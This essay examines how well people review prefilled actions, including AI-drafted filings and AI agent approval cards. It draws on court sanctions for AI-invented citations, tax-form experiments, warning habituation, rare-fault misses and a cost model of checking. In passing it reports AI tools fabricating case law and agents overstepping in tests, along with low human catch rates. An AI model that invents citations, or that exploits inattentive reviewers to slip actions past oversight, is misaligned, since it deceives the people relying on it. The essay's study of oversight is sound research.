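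Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the downloaded data. Only 587 of the 1,492 American entries involved a lawyer, while 885 involved people representing themselves. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

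Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes in a legal database, so these failures are hard to excuse. Lawyers kept filing invented cases for three years after *Mata* made the news, but that doesn't show that liability doesn't work. Lawyers also used AI much more over those years, and judges and opponents learned to look for fakes. The number of fakes caught could rise even if each lawyer were checking more carefully.

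The database contains only failures that came to a court's attention, so it can't be used to calculate how often lawyers catch invented citations. That would also require knowing how many they removed before filing and how many got through unnoticed, and nobody knows either number.

Penalties vary widely. Among the American lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and other violations. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), when a federal court asked for copies of the four cases, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages that didn't include them.

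Courts often base the penalty partly on what the lawyer did after being caught. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly, but less reason to check beforehand than a fixed penalty for every invented citation would.

Using a reputable tool is no defence. In the *Farris* case, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers, and the appeals court said that such tools still carry a risk of errors. Lawyers can also be held responsible for a brief they had little chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over one brief. One of them said he had received it at the last minute but took responsibility,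 and the judge fined only the other two.

Some courts want a more explicit promise. A rule change described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. The appeals court in *Fletcher* had considered a certification rule for AI and decided against one. A lawyer who signs a filing without reading it could sign a certificate the same way, though a specific statement about citations might remind a hurried lawyer to look them up.

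In both *Mata* and the Ohio case, the opposing side pointed out the problem. Opposing lawyers act as a second reviewer in litigation, since they have access to the same legal databases and gain from finding a fault. Most prefilled actions have no such reviewer. For example, a supplier who is overpaid has no strong incentive to report it, and a thief who receives a payment has no incentive at all.

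### Denials signed in bulk

The insurer Cigna set up its claim reviews so that its doctors didn't need to check the denials they signed, according to a March 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. A program called PxDx compared the tests and procedures on a claim with those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch and without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

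Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost care that patients have already received.

PxDx is a simple matching program, not an AI agent, but the doctor had the same role as anyone who approves a queue of prefilled actions. The timing is better evidence of rubber-stamping than an approval rate would be, because nobody can read a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. It doesn't show what share of errors the doctors caught, which Cigna could have measured by planting errors in the queue, as some software for drafting police reports does.

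Cigna customers sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. The judge was ruling on whether the complaint was strong enough to continue, not on whether the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims properly. Whether such a sign-off counts as human review is a separate legal question. It was a very weak check on errors, however skilled the doctors were, because doctors can't use their medical training to catch errors in files they don't open.

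## Does filling in the form change what people report?

Research on tax returns compares people who correct a prepared form with people who start from a blank one, a comparison Biro's study of physicians didn't make. In many countries the tax authority fills in part of the return with figures from employers and banks, and the taxpayer corrects it if necessary and submits it. A government office, not an AI agent, prepares the form, but the taxpayer's task is much like reviewing a prefilled action, and the taxpayer is still legally responsible for the result.

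### Blank, correct and wrong entries

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017), in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, tested 554 UK taxpayers. Each participant filed an online return for an invented person, using a profile that listed the person's income and expenses. The income included two payments for self-employed work of 25,200 and 27,100 units of an experimental currency worth 50 pence per thousand. Participants kept the person's income after tax at 40%, so they earned more if they declared less. The chance of an audit never exceeded 10%, and the fine was half the unpaid tax.

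Some participants got a blank field for self-employment income. Others got a field prefilled with a figure that was correct, too low because it omitted the 27,100 payment, or too high because it included the 25,200 payment twice. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Does Using Behavioural Prompts in Pre-Populated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (2015), the instructions warned that prefilled figures might be wrong. An honest return would have declared 69,800 in taxable income, leaving aside one expense the researchers couldn't verify.

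| Self-employment income on the form | Participants | Mean taxable income declared | Compared with a blank field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 80 | 58,629 | |
| Correct (52,300) | 88 | 61,936 | 6% higher |
| Too low (25,200) | 82 | 49,456 | 16% lower |
| Too high (77,500) | 83 | 67,711 | 15% higher |

When a field was prefilled with the correct amount, 99% of participants submitted the right amount, compared with 75% of those who started from a blank field. But people still misreported the fields they filled in themselves, and the share whose whole return was accurate rose only from just over two thirds to 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

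Prefilling a figure that was too low increased underreporting more than prefilling the correct figure reduced it. With a blank field, 28% of participants declared too little, compared with 52% with the low figure. On these averages, prefilling would reduce the income people declare if more than about a quarter of the entries were too low.

### Who corrects an error?

One would expect people to correct errors that cost them money and leave errors that benefit them. Correcting an overstated tax bill is certain to save money, while correcting an understated one only avoids a possible fine, as Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015) explain in *Tax Reporting Behavior*.

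In an experiment reported in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* (Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues, 2020), compliance was highest on correctly prefilled returns, followed by blank returns, returns that overstated the tax owed, and returns that understated it. Some participants also had to confirm that each figure was accurate, which raised compliance only when the return overstated the tax. Presumably, confirmation made some people check the figures again, but they corrected errors only if they wanted to.

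The UK experiment fits the expectation less well. Of the 82 participants who got the low figure, 27 (33%) left it unchanged, as did 28 (34%) of the 83 who got the high figure. Those 28 declared too much, although this cost them about £5 each and couldn't gain them anything. The 2015 version also gives a much smaller share for the high figure, just over 10%, but only after excluding everyone who declared too much.

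Some other participants left the high figure in place and then overstated their expenses by at least enough to cancel the excess. They had apparently noticed the error but would rather enter a false expense than change the authority's number.

So people can have a reason to correct an error and still not notice it. The two experiments are compatible if a large minority of people never compare the prefilled figure with anything, and self-interest affects only the rest. Fonseca and Grimshaw didn't combine the high figure with a confirmation step, so this can't be tested with their data. Their two errors differed in kind as well as direction. The form listed the payments that the authority knew about, and a payment listed twice may be easier to spot than one that isn't listed.

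Fonseca and Grimshaw tried three ways of getting people to correct the low figure. The first was a lock, which made participants tick a box before they could edit the field and tick it again to confirm the new amount. With the lock, mean declared income fell further, to 44,547, and the share who kept the low figure rose from about a third to almost half. An approval card that takes one click to accept but several to edit might have a similar effect.

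The second was a message, always on the screen, telling people that most taxpayers in their position declared more than 40,000 and that lower amounts were more likely to lead to an audit. People had to tick a box to proceed, but the message made no significant difference. The third was the same message, shown only to people who tried to submit less than 40,000. That raised mean declared income to 55,660, close to the result for a blank field. But the researchers knew the true income when they chose the threshold, and a real tax authority or an agent's developer usually wouldn't know it.

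### What the form leaves out

Taxpayers could gain by not reporting the payment that the UK form left out. Finnish tax records cover the opposite case, in which the form left out items that would have saved people money.

In 1995 Finland began to replace blank tax returns with partly prefilled ones, which people had to amend only if something was wrong or missing. Municipalities used different rules to choose who got them first. *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) uses this variation to match each person who first received a prefilled return between 1995 and 1997 with someone elsewhere who met the same criteria but still had to complete a full return.

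The authority didn't prefill deductions such as the cost of travelling to work. About 44% of recipients had claimed at least one of these deductions the year before, and the prefilled return reduced the share by 12.6 percentage points, more than a quarter. The share of people reporting income that the authority hadn't prefilled, such as rent and dividends, also fell by 1.3 points from 9.4%.

The opposite happened with mortgage interest, which the authority began to prefill in 1997. The share of people with that deduction rose by about five percentage points from 21.5%, so some taxpayers had apparently been missing out on it until the authority entered it for them. Overall, prefilling had no measurable effect on total taxable income or tax paid.

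Most of the entries that disappeared were small. Kotakorpi and Laamanen think the best explanation is that taxpayers were saving effort, because someone with a small claim could now do nothing and avoid studying the rules. They think it less likely that people dropped false claims after seeing how much the authority knew. Auditors are more likely to question large claims than small ones, and taxpayers who feared detection should have reported more of their other income rather than less.

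The records don't include what people actually earned and spent, so some of the lost deductions may have been illegitimate. The reform also changed both what was on the form and whether people had to respond, and much of the effect may have come from letting them do nothing. An agent's draft makes a similar pair of changes, since it fills in the content and lets the user finish the task with one click, without going through its steps.

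A missing deduction is an *error of omission*, so unlike a wrong amount, it doesn't appear on the screen. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that nothing in a draft points to a missing precedent or fact, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. Omissions are also common, making up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits of AI-drafted clinical notes that *One note in three* (2026) compares.

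But people aren't necessarily worse at catching omissions than other errors. As *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out, the physicians in Biro's study caught both at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of the time. They knew from their training what a reply should contain. In Dissanayake's experiment, the silent defect that most participants caught was also an omission: the code ignored refunds.

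If a reviewer expects something to be there, they can notice that it is missing without redoing all the work. A taxpayer who has never heard of the deduction for travel to work won't expect to see it.

### Inattention, trust or advantage-taking?

Someone who submits a wrong figure may not have looked at it. They may have looked but trusted whoever prepared it, as clinicians can defer to a wrong suggestion from software. Or they may have seen the error and kept quiet because it helped them. The tax studies can only partly separate these explanations.

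Knowingly taking advantage of errors can't explain the 28 UK participants who declared too much, or the Finns who stopped making legitimate claims. It's harder to prove that a particular person did take advantage of an error. Of the 27 people who left the low figure unchanged, 12 also misreported something else, so they were willing to cheat, but they may still have missed this error. The other 15 reported everything else accurately.

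Those 15 could have been careless, or they could have been willing to leave a false figure in place but not to type one themselves. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021) use the difference between leaving a false figure and typing one to explain why prefilled returns can lower compliance, which happened in two online experiments, in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*.

The time people took is some evidence of carelessness. Among participants with a blank field, those who declared too little took about 90 seconds longer than honest ones, perhaps because they were weighing the risk. Participants who left the low prefilled figure unchanged took 142 seconds on average, about as long as honest participants. But leaving a figure unchanged takes no typing, so this comparison is rough.

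In 2015 Fonseca and Grimshaw leaned towards the view that people accepted the low figure knowingly, because compliance was no better when participants had to tick a box to proceed with it. This is weak evidence, because people can tick a box without reading the text beside it. They also reported that more participants admitted to evasion in a questionnaire if their form had a low figure. The 2017 paper used different categories for the answers, and the mix was about the same for every form. The results in both versions are consistent with several explanations.

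Bruner's experiment, in which 383 students filed returns over 20 rounds, provides better evidence of deliberate behaviour. Some returns had a prefilled deduction, which was wrong a quarter of the time. Bruner and colleagues found that when the deduction was too generous, students under-reported more tax overall, mainly by hiding income on a line that was never prefilled. Students who had overlooked the error would have left the deduction alone and filled in the rest as usual.

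Finnish landlords who don't declare their rent also seem to include both people who forget or don't know how and people who know they should. *Tax Compliance in the Rental Housing Market* (Eerola, Kosonen and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of letters to landlords. According to the Finnish research institute VATT, information helps landlords who forget or don't know how to report rent, but letters about stricter enforcement worked best. A warning also reminds landlords to report, but its extra effect over plain information suggests that some knew they should have declared the rent.

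Trust is the hardest of the three to isolate. In both the UK and the Finnish study, the tax authority (real or simulated) prepared every prefilled return, so neither can show whether people would have checked more carefully if the figures had come from someone else. An experiment could test this by giving people identical forms and varying who they are told filled them in.

*OmniFill* (2023) tested an AI form-filler with 18 people. Many said they would notice obvious errors but might miss an incorrect fact or a changed phone number. Four said that people often make mistakes with phone numbers too, and that they trusted the tool more. These are opinions, not measurements of how many errors people caught, but they concern errors that a person can catch only by checking the original.

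### An expense claim with two errors

Suppose an agent prepares an employee's expense claim after a business trip. The hotel cost £140, but the agent enters £240 and leaves out a £30 taxi ride. The employee looks over the claim before submitting it. We can infer what the employee would probably do from the tax studies, but they didn't test expense claims or AI agents.

The hotel error is £100 in the employee's favour. They'll submit it if they don't notice it, and even if they do, they have a financial reason to say nothing. A box to confirm each amount would probably do little, because in Van Dijk's experiment confirmation helped only with errors that cost the person money. A warning that appears only when a hotel bill is unusually high might work better, as the triggered message did in the UK.

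The employee would want to correct the taxi error, but nothing on the claim would remind them of the ride. The Finnish results suggest that some people would not correct such a small amount even if they remembered the ride.

Employees may make both errors less often than the UK participants did. They know their own trip, whereas the participants worked from an invented person's profile, and a false claim could lose them their job rather than a few pounds. But they could also blame the agent for the £240, an excuse they wouldn't have if they had typed it themselves.

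The owner of the firm in the invoice example has no such conflict of interest, because a payment to the wrong account costs the firm money. The owner is therefore a better person to approve the payment, but may still approve it without checking. A third of the UK participants who got the high figure left it unchanged, even though this cost them money.

The employer could ask a manager to approve the expense claim as well. The manager would have good reason to compare the £240 with the hotel receipt, but little reason to look for a taxi that nobody had claimed. To notice the missing taxi, the employee would need something to compare the claim with, such as a list of card payments from the trip.

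## Why do people stop reading confirmation dialogs?

Security researchers studied confirmation dialogs for years before AI agents began producing them, and found evidence for three reasons why people stop reading. The first is habituation to repeated dialogs. The second is *learned acceptance*, in which people learn that they have to agree to most dialogs to continue, and then agree to ones they have never seen before. The third is rarity, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults seldom occur. All three can affect an agent's approval card at once, but they need different fixes. Redesigning the card may regain some attention, but bad actions will still be just as rare.

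### What repetition does to attention

When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a model of it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model and responds less when they match. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) describes this habituation as a survival mechanism that lets organisms ignore what is irrelevant and save energy for what matters. Biologists have found it in people, rats and single-celled organisms.

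In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people the same security warnings repeatedly and measured their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. An earlier experiment by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a decline for pictures of ordinary software as well. They concluded that people habituate because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless.

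The scanner studies are small. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) scanned 25 people, and a later five-day study scanned only 15. Participants in the five-day study saw each picture for three seconds and rated how serious the warning was, so they had nothing to approve or refuse. The brain's response may also weaken partly because a familiar picture takes less work to recognise.

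*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which reports the five-day study, also describes a field experiment that tested whether behaviour changes too. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked Android apps every weekday. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw about five screens a day, more than a third of which included a forbidden permission. Among students whose screen always had the same design, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55%. The fall was smaller when the design kept changing.

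In a final survey, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They apparently still cared about the rules but had stopped looking closely. Habituation may not explain the whole fall. Refusing an app meant finding another one, and because the apps were safe, students may have learned that breaking the rules had no consequences.

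Rest helped somewhat. The odds that a student refused a risky app were roughly twice as high after a break of at least a day. In the scanner, attention also partly recovered between days, but it still declined over the week.

An approval card usually keeps the same layout while the payee, amount and account number change, so the firm's owner in the invoice example has to notice a change in a card that looks familiar. People seem to be bad at this. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two thirds.

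### Agreeing in order to continue

People can accept a dialog out of habit even the first time they see it. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary reduced acceptance, although findings in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase it.

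Böhme and Köpsell blame licence agreements. People have to accept them to install software, so they get used to accepting anything that looks like one. People may also have learned from the voluntary wording that they could refuse. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who thinks they have no choice has little reason to read.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues list two other experiments with similar results. In one, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of them later said this was because they see warnings every day. In the other, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

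An agent may train its own users to stop reading confirmation dialogs. A user who has approved fifty harmless permission prompts may not read the next one, even if it asks them to approve a transfer, because it appears in the same kind of box. *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, examines how habituation to frequent notifications might carry over to rare warnings.

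Android's old permission screens gave people a lot of practice in agreeing. When Felt, Ha and colleagues studied them in *Android Permissions* (2012), users saw an app's permissions on a final page, after pressing "Download". They could accept all of the permissions or cancel the installation, and about 90% of apps asked for at least one.

In one study, researchers watched 24 people install an app on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew that the page listed them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to look at it but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that wanted her location, but so many asked for it that she gradually stopped worrying. In a separate survey, 17.5% of 308 Android users said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

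Most people wouldn't have understood the permissions screen even if they had read it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The marking was strict, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice, but the layout probably misled people too. Permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls.

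Yet 22 of the 25 people in the laboratory study considered other users' reviews when choosing an app. They were willing to read something that helped them choose, but skipped a page that was hard to understand and appeared after they had decided.

Cookie banners have made confirmation dialogs a routine part of using the web. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) examined 1,000 cookie notices from popular websites in the European Union. About 86% offered no choice beyond confirming, and 57% used design to steer people towards accepting. They then tested different notices for about four months on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop.

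Highlighted buttons and preselected boxes in cookie notices had a large effect on how many people accepted, which suggests that people hadn't simply learned to say yes. When all the boxes started out empty, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for every purpose. Visitors were most likely to interact with a notice at the bottom left, mainly because of the content it covered. Many seem to have done whatever cleared the screen with the least effort, and the designer determined whether that counted as consent. On an approval card, the agent has already filled in every field, and approving usually takes the least effort.

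### When faults are rare

Airport screeners mostly look at bags with nothing wrong in them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) imitated this in the laboratory with a search task somewhat like baggage screening. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007) in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

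At those rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. They miss a much larger share of the rare targets, but far fewer targets in total. Similarly, a more reliable agent could make its user a worse reviewer and still leave fewer bad actions uncaught.

Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing end each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target, but only after they had started to press the key for "nothing here". They asked 20 adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people who couldn't go back missed 31% of the tools. Those who could go back missed 27% at first and 10% after their corrections.

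These participants took less than three seconds per image on average, perhaps like someone clearing a queue of drafted emails. A chance to undo would help such a person if they noticed the wrong recipient just after pressing send, but not if they never looked at the recipient.

Expertise and a slower pace don't seem to stop people from missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would affect radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, but later research on mammograms by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe suggests that it does. According to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, participants missed 30% of cancers in their clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when they read them among many other cancer cases.

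People also adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The owner might become good at catching the agent's usual mistakes, such as wrong dates, but still miss a forged account number that appears once in three years of invoices.

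*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a new explanation of the rarity effect. Sixty people looked for a T among Ls, and the researchers regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most analyses, rarity explained little once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

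Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, partly because several of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well. They also relied on people to report their own lapses in attention. But if they are right about mind-wandering, a reviewer who misses a rare fault may be bored rather than hurried. When there was no target to find, people took slightly longer if their minds had wandered, so a long pause before an approval isn't proof of careful reading.

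### Warnings that people obey

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested whether people ignore nearly every security warning. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users continued past, for more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users.

Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and about a quarter of Chrome's. The rates were higher for warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's security certificate, at a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

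Most people obeyed most warnings about malware and phishing, even though they were using their own computers and wanted to reach the site. This is stronger evidence about everyday behaviour than a laboratory study with a few dozen participants. It also shows that years of dialogs have not made people incapable of responding to one.

The warnings that people usually obeyed described a specific attack and were seldom false alarms. They filled the window, so nobody could overlook them, and users could easily obey them by leaving the site. Certificate warnings filled the window too, but legitimate websites often trigger them by letting a certificate expire or setting it up incorrectly, so many users must have continued past one without harm.

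Chrome's users continued past certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and false alarms can't explain the difference. Firefox made people click more times to continue. By default, it also remembered their decision, so they didn't keep seeing the same warning on a site they trusted. The browsers also had different users, and a comparison of field data can't show how much each difference contributed.

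A high click-through rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that people are making mistakes. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues note that in Akhawe and Felt's data, users heeded the warning for the most common certificate error least often and responded to it fastest. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, which it may be, but users may also have learned that this error was usually harmless.

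Some people pay attention even to poorly designed screens. In the Android study, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe specific times when permissions had made them cancel an installation. The students who saw the same permission screen for three weeks were still refusing more than half of the risky apps at the end. Anthropic measured a catch rate of only 13.6% for dangerous commands. One likely reason for the difference is that the students had a short list of things to refuse, while Anthropic's testers didn't know to look for anything.

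### Approving something you asked for

A browser shows a malware warning only when it has detected something suspicious, so the warning is evidence of danger, and people can obey it correctly without reading past the heading. An agent that asks before every payment shows the same card for good and bad payments, and a few digits in the account number may be the only sign of a bad one. Akhawe and Felt's results show that people respond to warnings, but not that they would read those digits.

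The owner also asked for this payment. Someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find what they need elsewhere, but an owner who refuses the transfer still has to pay the supplier. Once the owner sees the right supplier's name, they may stop reading because they assume the agent understood the request.

Most of the agent's earlier payments were probably right too, which gives the owner a reason to trust this one. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems, much of it in simulated cockpits. The review found that complacency, which means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't get rid of it.

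People also tend to catch fewer of a system's failures as it becomes more reliable. In one experiment, participants detected far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. An agent that handles invoices well every week while the owner answers the phone would create almost ideal conditions for complacency. But the participants were monitoring a continuous process, while the owner at least has to stop and click to approve each payment.

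Other features of prefilled actions should encourage people to read them before approving. The owner knows what they asked for, whereas users of Android permission screens often didn't understand a request for "full Internet access". The owner also cares about the content of the action, as people choosing an app cared about its reviews.

The recent experiments with agents don't show which mechanism reduces checking the most. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but by then they had seen the same dialog dozens of times and found almost nothing wrong. Habituation, rarity and complacency could each explain that decline. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants seemed to take less care after a single correct solution. If that result holds up, it fits complacency better than habituation, which would have had little time to develop. To separate the mechanisms,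 researchers would need to vary the number of requests, the share of bad ones and the look of the dialog independently.

It's also hard to tell complacency from good judgement. As Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, a person who checks a reliable system only occasionally will sometimes miss a failure even if they check as often as they should. If the owner examines one payment in ten and misses the forged invoice among the other nine, they may have stopped paying attention, or they may have decided, perhaps correctly, that examining all ten wasn't worth the time.

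## When is a check worth the time it takes?

An owner who examines only one payment in ten is trading time against mistakes. For a single prefilled action, the average value of a review is:

p × c × L − T − (1 − p) × f × R

Here p is the chance that the action is bad, c is the catch rate, and L is the loss if a bad action goes through. Their product is the average loss that a review prevents. T is the cost of the reviewer's time. The last term covers good actions refused by mistake, where f is the false-rejection rate and R is the cost of each false rejection, such as the time spent preparing the payment again.

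If the reviewer never refuses a good action, f is zero and the last term disappears. The review then breaks even when p = T / (c × L). If bad actions are rarer than that, the review isn't worth the time it takes.

### A glance or a full minute

Suppose a bad payment costs the firm $500 and the owner's time is worth $60 an hour. A five-second glance costs about 8 cents. If it catches 13.6% of bad payments, the rate Anthropic measured for dangerous commands, it saves an average of $68 per bad payment and breaks even when about 0.12% of payments are bad. A 60-second review costs $1. If it catches 80% of bad payments, it saves an average of $400 per bad payment and breaks even when 0.25% of payments are bad.

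These catch rates are only illustrative. The 80% is an assumption. Anthropic's testers were approving commands, not payments, and the time they spent on each was not reported.

| Loss from a bad payment | Share of payments that are bad | Value of a 5-second glance | Value of a 60-second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| $500 | 0.1% | −$0.02 | −$0.60 |
| $50,000 | 1% | $67.92 | $399.00 |
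| $50,000 | 0.1% | $6.72 | $39.00 |

With $500 at stake, neither check is worth the time if fewer than 0.12% of payments are bad. Between 0.12% and 0.28%, the glance is the better choice. Above 0.28%, the full minute is worth more, though the glance is still better than no check.

With $50,000 at stake, both break-even rates fall a hundredfold, to about 0.0012% and 0.0025%. Even if only one payment in a thousand is bad, a check that catches 80% of the bad ones is worth the owner's time if it takes less than 40 minutes.

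A check that has no chance of finding the fault isn't worth making, even when the possible loss is large. If an invoice is forged, the owner will almost never be able to tell from the payment screen, however long they look, so c is close to zero. Phoning the supplier might take five minutes and catch nearly every forgery. That call costs $5, so it breaks even when about 1% of invoices are forged if $500 is at stake, and when 0.01% are forged if $50,000 is at stake.

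Wrongly rejecting good payments can cost more than reviewing them. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the owner refused good payments at the same rate and spent five minutes redoing each one, that would add about 15 cents per payment, nearly twice the cost of the glance. The break-even rate would then rise from 0.12% to 0.34%.

Wrong blocks by a machine reviewer can waste very little time, because each one usually takes one retry by the agent rather than five minutes of a person's time. In Anthropic's March tests, its machine reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

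### From one action to thousands

If one payment in a thousand is bad, a firm that makes 1,000 payments has a 63% chance of making at least one bad one. That alone doesn't justify reviewing them all, because the cost of reviewing grows with the number of payments just as the expected losses do. With $500 at stake in each payment, 1,000 one-minute reviews would cost $1,000 and prevent $400 of losses on average.

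Skipping checks becomes more harmful when one mistake leads to others. Suppose the agent saves a wrong account number and uses it for the next 40 payments before anyone notices. Catching the error at the first payment would save $20,000. If the chance of such an error is 0.1%, a one-minute review of that payment is worth $20 on average. An owner who thinks of each payment as a separate $500 risk would skip the review.

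*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread from one action to the next, so the expected harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the average harm exceeds the cost of a review, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In one example, the initial harm per action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The one-fifth figure depends on an assumed rate of spread, which a real firm would have to estimate.

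Occasional checks also show whether p has changed. An owner who stops checking because only 0.1% of payments are bad may not notice when a software update raises the rate to 1%. The formula for a single review leaves out the value of that information.

But each extra check may make the next one worse. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% in long sessions. If the owner's fell as much, the break-even rate for a glance with $500 at stake would rise from about 0.1% to 0.33%.

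*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review.

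This follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and a different curve could give a different answer. But it shows how reviewing everything could be less safe than reviewing a selection. The selection has to be reasonably good, because an unreviewed action has a catch rate of zero.

### When someone else bears the loss

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that ignoring security advice is often rational. On this view, advice is worth following only if the effort is less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in the harm's probability. For a review, that reduction is p × c, so Herley's condition matches the formula above when there are no false rejections.

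If an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses six minutes a year. Advice that prevented every such attack would therefore be worth following only if it took less than a second a day. Herley applied the same reasoning to reading web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. Doing so for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year and prevent an average loss of 2.22 minutes.

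Herley argues that security experts justify advice by the worst that could happen, while users respond to what usually happens. Designers of approval cards make the same mistake as the experts if they warn of fraud on every payment when fraud is extremely rare.

Averages can mislead too. A firm can absorb many $500 mistakes, but a loss that would bankrupt it deserves more caution than its average cost suggests. Herley's calculations also treat the rate of attacks as fixed, but thieves who learned that nobody checked account numbers would have good reason to send more forged invoices.

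A check is worth less to a reviewer who doesn't bear the loss from a mistake. Herley noted that banks appeared to absorb nearly all their customers' losses from online fraud, and that US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 for unauthorised transfers reported within two days. A customer could therefore sensibly ignore a precaution that would have saved the bank money.

Suppose an employee approves the firm's payments and personally bears 5% of any loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus. A $500 mistake then costs the employee $25. If they value their time at $1 a minute, the one-minute review is worth it to them only when at least 5% of payments are bad, but it is worth it to the firm when at least 0.25% are. At an error rate of 1%, the employee is better off skipping every review. Over 10,000 payments, this would cost the firm about $30,000, after subtracting the value of the time saved.

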